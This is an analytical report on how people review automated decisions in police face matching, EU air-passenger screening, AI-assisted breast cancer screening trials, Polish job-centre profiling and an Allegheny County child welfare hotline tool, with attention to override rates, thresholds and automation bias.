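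The test results can't simply be combined with a guess about human accuracy, because the software makes the operator's task harder than an ordinary comparison of two faces. It selects the photographs most similar to the search image from a database of 19 million. If the suspect isn't in the database, the operator sees a page of people who all look somewhat like the suspect and should reject every one.

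The length of the list matters a lot here. Suppose an operator wrongly accepts 1% of the lookalikes, which would be very good performance. With 10 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that the operator accepts at least one of them. With 200 candidates, the number that the laboratory assumed as a maximum, the chance rises to about 87%. (This assumes that the operator judges each face separately. Someone who stops at the first good match or compares all the faces with each other will have a different error rate.)

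A shorter list would lose few correct matches if the search image is good. In the Cognitec test, the right photograph came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the collection. Mansfield had earlier suggested that NEC's software return about 10 candidates instead of 200. Police forces might accept a shorter list more readily than a higher threshold, since they would still get a lead from a blurred image. But the software could still rank the wrong person first.

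The investigating officer adds real protection only by checking something other than the two faces that someone else has already compared. Finding out whether the suspect was in prison or at work on the day of the crime could expose a mistake that both people would make when comparing the faces. A previous conviction for theft is weak support for a match in a shoplifting case, because the database consists of people the police have arrested before, and someone matched by mistake may well have such a conviction too.

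The Home Office's summary omits how often operators reject every candidate. That figure would be more useful alongside planted tests like those the EDPS recommends. Here, the tests would be searches for people who police know aren't in the database. Police could then compare operators' errors by ethnic group and find out whether the human check reduces the software's bias or adds to it.

### Air passengers and the Court's requirements

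Airlines in the EU send booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. The records include contact details, payment information and itineraries. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, the unit's software compares every passenger's data with databases of people authorities are looking for, or with fixed criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person reviews each hit before the unit may send it to the police or another competent authority.

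A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law that implemented the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (21 June 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The Court noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of every six people the software had identified were incorrect matches.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that this figure should have been ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. The Court disagreed because the system had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows.

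Settling this dispute requires considering how many passengers the software flags and what happens to them, as well as the share of false hits. If the software flags 600 passengers out of a million and 100 turn out to need further examination, five out of six hits are wrong, but 999,400 passengers never receive any individual attention. If it flags 60,000 and 10,000 need further examination, the share is the same but the intrusion is 100 times larger. An analyst who reads a booking and closes the file also does less harm than an officer who questions someone at the gate. EDRi's objection to collecting everyone's data would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Verfassungsblog (2023) criticises the Court for never clarifying how many false alerts would make a system disproportionate.

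The five-in-six figure is also an override rate of at least 83%. It is good evidence that the reviewers didn't routinely confirm the software's output, but an override rate doesn't measure how often reviewers were right.

#### What the reviewers must do

The Court set unusually detailed requirements for the review:

- **Individual review.** A person must check every hit before the unit passes it on. The unit has to stop there if the review finds nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion, or if it has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
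- **Priority over the software.** The authority that receives the case can't take a decision with serious effects only because of the automated result. It must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.
- **Objective criteria.** Reviewers need clear criteria for judging whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
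- **Consistent practice.** National rules must guide reviewers clearly enough to ensure a uniform practice within the unit.
- **Records and resources.** The unit must document its processing, including the human reviews, and have the staff and equipment to do the work.

Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. They don't necessarily get to see the criteria during the administrative procedure.

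Two analysts can agree on most hits without applying the same standard. Suppose they separately review the same 600 hits and each confirms 100. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 72% of the hits, because both would reject most of them. A unit therefore should not report 72% agreement as proof of uniform practice. It should look at the hits that at least one analyst confirmed. With random choices, the second analyst would confirm only about 17 of the first one's 100.

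Reviewers can also be consistent and still be wrong. If the unit's guidance treats every ticket bought in cash as suspicious, two analysts may agree on almost every case while burdening the same innocent travellers each time. The Court requires the screening criteria themselves to take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. For example, an analyst might learn that a passenger with a last-minute one-way ticket makes the same trip every few weeks. The unit must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false hits, so reviewers' reasons for rejecting hits should go back to the people who set the criteria.

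#### Limits on self-learning systems

Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the Court ruled out machine learning that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court also worried that opaque software could make the review pointless, since it might be impossible to understand why the software had flagged a particular passenger.

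A model that engineers train once and leave unchanged is a harder case. It arguably escapes the first objection because it doesn't modify itself. But if the analyst sees only "risk score 0.91", the analyst has nothing to verify and the passenger has nothing to challenge in court. The model would at least need to give specific reasons that a person can check against the booking.

### What reviewers can see and do

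Police and passenger units all have a person check the software's results, but the reviewers work under very different conditions:

| | Live cameras | Stored photographs | Air-passenger data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first check | Moments, before the person walks away | No need to decide on the spot | Up to 24 hours in Belgium |
| What the reviewer sees first | A camera image and a watchlist photograph | The search image and a list of similar faces | Booking data and the database entry or criterion behind the hit |
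| How to resolve a doubt | Ask the person and check documents | Look for other evidence in the investigation | Compare further details and consult the review criteria |
| Who acts on the result | An officer nearby | An investigating officer | The police or another competent authority |
| Effect of wrongly accepting a match | A stop in public | An innocent person becomes a suspect | Further examination, possibly at the airport |

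An officer on the street can get the best evidence by questioning the person, but that requires a stop. A force should therefore use a high threshold and a short watchlist so that few false alerts reach officers. It can't justify a lower threshold by saying that officers will clear up mistakes, because doing so takes the stopped person's time. It took 30 minutes in Thompson's case at London Bridge.

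The other two settings allow a lower threshold in principle, because someone can reject a false match at a desk before it affects anyone, but only if reviewers have enough time. At a lower threshold, where 56% of database searches produce possible matches, reviewers would have 14,000 searches to check each month. At 15 minutes each, that would take 3,500 hours. At a higher threshold, where 14% of searches produce possible matches, it would take 875 hours. A police chief who prefers the lower threshold should be able to show who will work the additional 2,625 hours a month.

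## AI triage in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, researchers have tested the threshold, the software and the reviewers together, whereas the laboratory tests of police face matching left out the operators who check the results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to ordinary screening or to screening in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read their images.

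### Screening with two readers

Few women who attend screening have breast cancer. In MASAI's control group, radiologists found it in 5 of every 1,000. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). The readers can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. A false alert is the recall of a woman who doesn't have cancer. A missed case often becomes an interval cancer, which is diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

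A second reader finds few extra cancers per examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first MASAI report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer, or 45 hours of work at 50 readings an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so it makes sense to ask which women benefit most from a second reader.

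### How MASAI used the score

The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its developer set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score, so a 10 means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth, not that it is certain to show cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the most suspicious 1% as "10H", for extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with this flag unless the finding was an obvious false alert.

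Lång and colleagues break down the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, without 10H | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10H | Two | 490 | 136 | about 4 |

The 10H group made up 1.2% of the women and contained 56% of the cancers found. These figures don't measure the software alone, because the radiologists knew the scores and may have searched harder when the score was high.

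The researchers wanted this because they expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before switching the marks on.

### Results up to 2026

The trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and 0.2% of the women who came for screening opted out. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancer rates.

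| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alerts | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings, 29% more cancers found and only seven more false alerts. Finding that many more cancers by lowering a threshold would normally cause many more false alerts. The researchers counted readings but didn't measure hours, and a radiologist may well spend longer on an examination that no colleague will check.

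The radiologists used their own judgment rather than simply accepting the software's flags. They were instructed to recall women in the 10H group but recalled only 39% of them. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, recalling everyone flagged 10H would have meant 301 more recalls, an increase of about a third. The override rate doesn't show how many of the women the radiologists cleared had cancer.

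The interval cancer rate was the trial's main outcome, because a screening method can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

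The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Part of the difference may be chance. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Some may never have harmed the woman, and finding these is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and that both groups had just three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a type that often stays harmless.

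In the trial, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Overdiagnosis also complicates this comparison, because sensitivity would rise even if every additional cancer found were harmless.

### What MASAI leaves open

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks on the images and the instruction about 10H. The trial tested these differences together, so it can't separate their effects. A hospital that adopts single reading without the marks therefore can't count on the same results.

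The trial also did not test another threshold. Suppose a second reader finds 10% more cancers than the first at every score, which is roughly what the 0.44 per 1,000 implies. Using the numbers for the first 40,000 women in the AI group, each extra cancer would take about 150 second readings at a score of 10, 2,100 at scores of 8 and 9, and 50,000 at scores of 1 to 7. The 2,100 is close to the 2,300 that programmes with standard double reading already accept. A programme that considers that many readings worthwhile could reasonably start double reading at a score of 8. Not counting consensus meetings, it would still save about 38% of readings, compared with 46% at the trial's threshold. But this depends on the 10% assumption, which may not hold at every score.

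The results also may not carry over to other scanners and populations. All the images came from one make of scanner and went to radiologists at a single Swedish centre, where recall rates were low by international standards. The researchers didn't record ethnicity. Even in this study, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, although the score was designed to put a tenth of them in that category. A programme elsewhere that copies the threshold could have a very different number of double readings.

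Trials with other workflows have had different results. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another prospective study, found only 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review averages the results of three trials but advises against using that average because the trials addressed different questions. A larger British trial has begun recruiting in Cambridge and is planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will test whether most images need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

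### A warning after the first reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which included 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI software, Vara. The software could warn radiologists after they had judged an examination to be normal.

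Vara used two thresholds to tag more than half of examinations as normal and select the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". It left those in between untagged, much like a referral band, except that people also read everything outside the band. If a radiologist cleared an examination in the safety net, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

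The software showed this alert for 2,233 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. After further discussion, they recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some of them. It's unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, but follow-up over two to three years should show how many of those women develop cancer.

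After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their list of cases before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases.

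The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They tested the new method in several ways, including on a fictitious intervention, where the result correctly showed almost no effect. Still, more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment, and some of the researchers worked for Vara's developer. MASAI is stronger evidence because it assigned participants at random.

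PRAIM also suggests how much radiologists add when the software tags an examination "normal". Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for accepted safety-net alerts. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading the 154,891 tagged examinations once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer.

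Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving these examinations to the software would cut readings by 57% and still find more cancers than standard double reading. But the software alone would then clear more than half of the women. If that counts as a decision with a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, the programme would need an exception that also allows the use of health data.

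### Why the order of judgement matters

A radiologist who reads an image before seeing the software's result makes an independent judgement. Suppose the radiologist and the software each miss 20 of 100 cancers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the radiologist reads first and accepts every correct alert, only the 4 cancers that both miss go undetected. If the radiologist sees the software's result first and then finds only half of the cancers it missed, 10 go undetected.

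If radiologists record their judgement of a mammogram before they see the AI score, the hospital can also count how often the score led them to change a correct judgement to a wrong one. It can't do this if the score is on the screen from the start.

AI results can be withheld from radiologists more strictly than they were in MASAI or PRAIM. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score from the beginning and the marks only later. In PRAIM, they could see the "normal" tag beforehand and the alert only later. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how *ScreenTrustCAD* also tested AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists couldn't see. Examinations above a set score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them.

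This protects the first two judgements but saves no readings before the meeting. MASAI saved readings by using the software's score to set the number of readers, so the software must score examinations first, but the radiologist doesn't have to see the score. A hospital could mix single and double readings in one list and reveal the score after the first judgement. It would then lose the benefit that MASAI's designers hoped to get by telling readers where cancer was likely. Radiologists might also read less carefully if they know a warning will follow.

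### When the suggestion is wrong

A 2023 experiment gives good reason to worry about showing radiologists the software's assessment first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

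| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it suggested a wrong one, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

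The radiologists never read the images without AI, which Diagnostic Imaging notes is an important limitation. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, their difficulty caused part of the fall, not automation bias. A BI-RADS category also isn't a diagnosis, so a wrong one doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

A smaller study, published in July 2026, did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Among the 14 cancers the software missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers'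 median experience as 14 years.

The readers coped much better with false alerts. Among the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. The product marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. With such a low threshold, readers may get used to dismissing marks and come to see an unmarked image as especially safe. The researchers recommend reducing missed cancers without adding marks, which would take a better model and not just a different threshold.

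### How both findings can hold

MASAI measured the overall effect on everyone screened, whereas the experiments focused on the cases that the software got wrong. AI can improve overall results and still make radiologists worse at reading those cases.

**Case mix** can determine whether AI helps a radiologist find more cancers overall or fewer. Suppose AI raises the share of cancers a radiologist finds by 10 percentage points (an invented figure) when the software has marked the cancer, and lowers it by 32 points (the fall in the 2026 study) when the software has missed it. The study's test set had 26 marked cancers and 14 missed ones, so the radiologist would find 2.6 more of the marked cancers and 4.5 fewer of the missed ones. If the software instead caught 32 of 40 cancers, which is plausible for ordinary screening, a radiologist with the same automation bias would find 3.2 more of the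 marked cancers and 2.6 fewer of the missed ones.

The **frequency of errors** has a similar effect. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the training round were wrong. At the accuracy rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time overall, and inexperienced ones 62%. If only 3% of the suggestions were wrong, those figures would rise to 81% and 78%. But when errors are rare, radiologists get little practice in spotting them. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists found only one cancer per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 9.

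**Reader skill** explains some of the difference. MASAI had 16 breast radiologists. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change. But in the 2026 mammography study, experience didn't protect readers from the software's misses.

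Laboratory conditions also affect the results. A radiologist in an experiment can't harm a patient and usually has no consensus meeting to consult. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the 2023 experiment may also have led radiologists to trust the system more than it deserved. But AI can still improve performance in artificial conditions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate overall with a real AI product than without it.

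Lång and colleagues concluded that the visible scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false alert rate stayed the same. That evidence is incomplete, since a radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers without recalling anyone unnecessarily. The later interval cancer results are better evidence. They rule out a large overall increase in missed cancers, but not harm to women with a particular type of cancer. For example, screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so it is worth checking in other trials.

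### Why this setting was easier to test

Breast screening has an unusually reliable way to check whether its decisions were right. A laboratory examines tissue from women with suspected cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry records cancers that appear later in women radiologists had cleared. By contrast, a benefits office that never investigates cleared files won't know how many cases it missed.

The researchers also knew how well screening worked before they changed it. They expected about 5 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3. They checked that rate after 80,000 women had enrolled. Throughout the trial, they also watched for a fall in the overall recall rate, which could have been an early sign of missed cancers. The control group let them separate the effect of the new procedure from changes in the women or the radiologists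 over time.

Follow-up has to continue when the software changes. PRAIM's AI models had three updates during the study, and radiologists may rely on any system more as they get used to it. The MASAI team planned to store the trial's mammograms so that it could run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This can show whether an update misses more cancers, but radiologists have to be tested again to find out how they respond to the new version's mistakes.

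## Overrides by staff in Polish job centres and a Pennsylvania child welfare hotline

Advisers in Polish job centres and call workers at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania could both overrule the software's score, but they did so at very different rates. Polish advisers changed the result in 0.58% of cases, according to an early official count. In Pennsylvania, workers decided against investigating about a third of the cases that the software had marked for mandatory investigation, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Neither service had an equivalent of the tissue samples and cancer registry that show whether a radiologist was right, so it is much harder to tell how many overrides were correct.

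### How the Polish software sorted people

Poland introduced its software in 2014, when job centres had far too little money for training, subsidised jobs and similar programmes. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people had received any such help in 2011. The software put each person in one of three groups, called profiles, which determined what help that person could apply for:

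| Profile | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find a job soon | Job placement, plus some other services if justified |
| II | People who needed more support | The full range, including training and subsidised work |
| III | People furthest from finding a job | No regular programmes, only special ones that few job centres offered |

The result depended on the answers to 24 questions. The software took eight answers from the job centre's records, which included age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. The adviser asked the other 16 questions in an interview and picked answers from fixed lists, which the labour ministry advised staff not to show to the jobseeker. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points if it suggested the jobseeker would be harder to employ. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market"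 and for "readiness" to enter it, weighted the two totals and compared the combined score with fixed thresholds.

The ministry chose the thresholds to produce groups of predetermined sizes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who studied its internal documents, found that it had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of all unemployed people.

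A quota can be a sensible way to share out a fixed budget, but the law required job centres to choose help that suited each person's needs, and the ministry didn't tell parliament or the public about the quota. The ministry never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. Officials and job centre staff had settled the first version of the points in discussion. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical analysis, concluded that the tool didn't meet basic standards for data quality or model choice. The thresholds also didn't produce the intended groups. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

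All this made the advisers' job as reviewers unusually difficult. No later event could prove that someone had belonged in profile II instead of profile III, whereas a blocked payment account either was or wasn't fraudulent.

### Why advisers rarely changed a profile

The 0.58% figure comes from a 2015 ministry document, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The document also reported that 49.3% of advisers had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 each adviser had 234 unemployed clients on average, so 0.58% amounts to one or two changes per caseload. Citing research from 2022, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of corrected profiles below 4%, which is still low.

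Satisfaction with the software doesn't explain the low override rate. In an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

Advisers had very little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about 7 minutes each, or 7 to 8 hours of interviews. Many advisers worked in shared rooms, where people might not want to mention an illness or a criminal conviction.

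Advisers could accept the software's result without any effort. To change it, they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that advisers feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Accepting an unsuitable profile was safer for the adviser, particularly since the unemployed person had no separate way to appeal against it.

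According to the EDPS, advisers also lacked sufficient training and clear guidelines on when and how to override the system. The ministry's handbook allowed a change if an adviser sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This covers someone the adviser suspects of lying, but does not clearly cover someone who answered honestly and still got an unsuitable profile.

According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Where overrides were banned, advisers had the formal power to overrule the software but could not use it. Other offices treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, so the same score could have different consequences in neighbouring towns.

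An override might also achieve little. Someone moved from profile III to profile II could apply for more programmes, but the job centre could still refuse for lack of money. Job centres with better results received extra funds, part of which they could pay to staff as bonuses. This gave them a reason to choose people who would probably find work anyway, and someone an adviser had moved out of profile III was unlikely to be one of them.

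Whatever the reasons, advisers changed too few profiles to have corrected many mistakes. If 10% of profiles were unsuitable (an invented figure), changing 0.58% of all profiles would have corrected fewer than 6 in 100 mistakes, even if every change was right.

### Changes that the log didn't record

The log included only changes made after the software had produced a profile. Advisers could also influence the profile earlier by how they recorded people's answers. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of the 22 possible answers mentioned homelessness or a criminal record. An adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. If the problem was personal hygiene, she chose a lack of job search skills and self-presentation. Advisers also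 described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated.

Conditional answers also left room for interpretation. If someone was willing to move abroad only for a good wage, the adviser had to decide quickly whether to count this as readiness for work. Either way, the log would record that the adviser had accepted the software's result.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it openly but sometimes worked around it. The override rate therefore understates how much influence advisers had. This influence didn't necessarily help unemployed people. A homeless person whom an adviser steered into profile III lost access to the regular programmes and couldn't see which answers the adviser had ticked. A manager can check a recorded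 override and its justification, but can't tell from a ticked box what the person said. The warning on the screen may even have encouraged advisers to make hidden changes by making open ones uncomfortable.

An organisation whose staff enter the data for a score can look for such workarounds. If unusually many people score just above or just below a threshold, staff may be adjusting answers to get the result they want. Having a different adviser interview a random sample of people again would show how much the result depends on who asks the questions.

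### How the scheme ended

The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the rules after a court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, which provided little help.

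Poland's Human Rights Commissioner had meanwhile taken the profiling scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. The labour minister defended it by arguing that job centre programmes were voluntary and that people could request a new profile at any time. But the data protection authority pointed out that anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and the free public health insurance that came with it.

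On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, but left it in force for 12 months after publication (Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018)). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain that parliament should have specified the data in the statute. The Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019. Since the Tribunal's objection was procedural, a better drafted statute might have kept the same questionnaire, thresholds and on-screen warning.

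### The score at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case and send a social worker to investigate. The call worker can look up hundreds of data points on the family, including earlier contact with child welfare services and criminal records. The tool condenses such data into a score from 1 to 20.

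As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the tool combines two models. One estimates the probability that a child will later be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each probability to the 20-point scale, on which each score covers about a twentieth of the children's records. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case.

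If at least one child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. The threshold therefore makes investigation the default and makes it harder to decide against one.

Using the highest score makes larger families more likely to get the label. If 15% of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, a case with three children would get the label 39% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller because siblings share much of their family history. Workers should still know about this effect when judging a high score.

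Even an accurate high score isn't enough to decide whether to investigate, because it predicts later events and can't show whether the caller's allegation is true. The county may also have investigated the same family a month earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time, and meant it mainly to help when the information from the call was incomplete or inconclusive.

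### Decisions based on wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated scores from incomplete data. The county disclosed the fault, which let the researchers study how workers responded to wrong scores, something they couldn't ethically have tested in an experiment. They recalculated the scores with the right data and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and corrected scores.

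The data covered January 2015 to December 2017, including the tool's first 17 months. The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases. This left 11,802 cases with 27,575 children's records.

| Cases | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| Would have had the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
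| Should have had the label, after launch | 71% |
| Had the label on the screen | 66% |
| Had the label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of all cases both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigated as many as it could, but after the launch they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They also overrode the mandatory label in 34% of cases, and more often (43%) when the label was a mistake.

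Hotline workers were even better at handling scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases whose corrected score was higher than the one shown, but only about 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

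A corrected score is only a prediction, so workers could have matched the corrected scores without making good decisions. The investigations provide some independent evidence. Among screened-in referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a child welfare case for more than half of those the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. After the launch, the share of all investigations that didn't lead to services fell from 63% to 56%. But these figures cover only families the county investigated, so they don't measure how many at-risk children the workers missed.

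Workers were also well placed to catch these errors. The zeros affected the tool's calculation, but the correct information, such as a family's long history of earlier calls, remained in the data system that workers could consult. If a model gives correct data the wrong weight, workers have no such discrepancy to find, so the result is little evidence of how well they would handle that kind of error.

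Workers may not have realised the tool was faulty. They could have reached the right decision by reading the file and listening to the caller, as they did before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind the score, which implies that they didn't. Good decisions in individual cases protected those families but didn't lead anyone to fix the queries.

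The study found no sign that workers' use of the tool increased racial disparities. After the launch, workers screened in a slightly smaller share of Black children's cases and a slightly larger share of white children's. Among cases that met the mandatory threshold, the screen-in rate rose for both groups and didn't appear to depend on poverty in the family's neighbourhood. These are comparisons over time, so they can't show whether workers reduced or increased a disparity in the scores themselves. That would require comparing workers' decisions with those the threshold alone would have produced.

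### Possible reasons for the difference

The two override rates aren't directly comparable. The Polish rate of 0.58% covers all profiles, while the Pennsylvania rate of 34% covers only cases with the mandatory label. Polish advisers could also influence a profile by choosing answers, whereas the Pennsylvania tool drew its data from existing records. The difference is still so large that the working conditions probably contributed to it.

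Access to independent information is the most convincing explanation. A call worker could compare the score with the caller's account and the original records. A Polish adviser met the person face to face, but most of the profile came from the adviser's own entries. An adviser who had just ticked 16 answers in four minutes had little other information with which to challenge the result.

**Professional training** only partly explains why staff overrode the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that call workers had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether workers who started after the launch would do as well. But before 2014, Polish advisers had also chosen for themselves who should get help, from target groups that included around 90% of unemployed people, and that experience wasn't enough to make them overrule the software. The lack of training on the new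 system may have mattered more.

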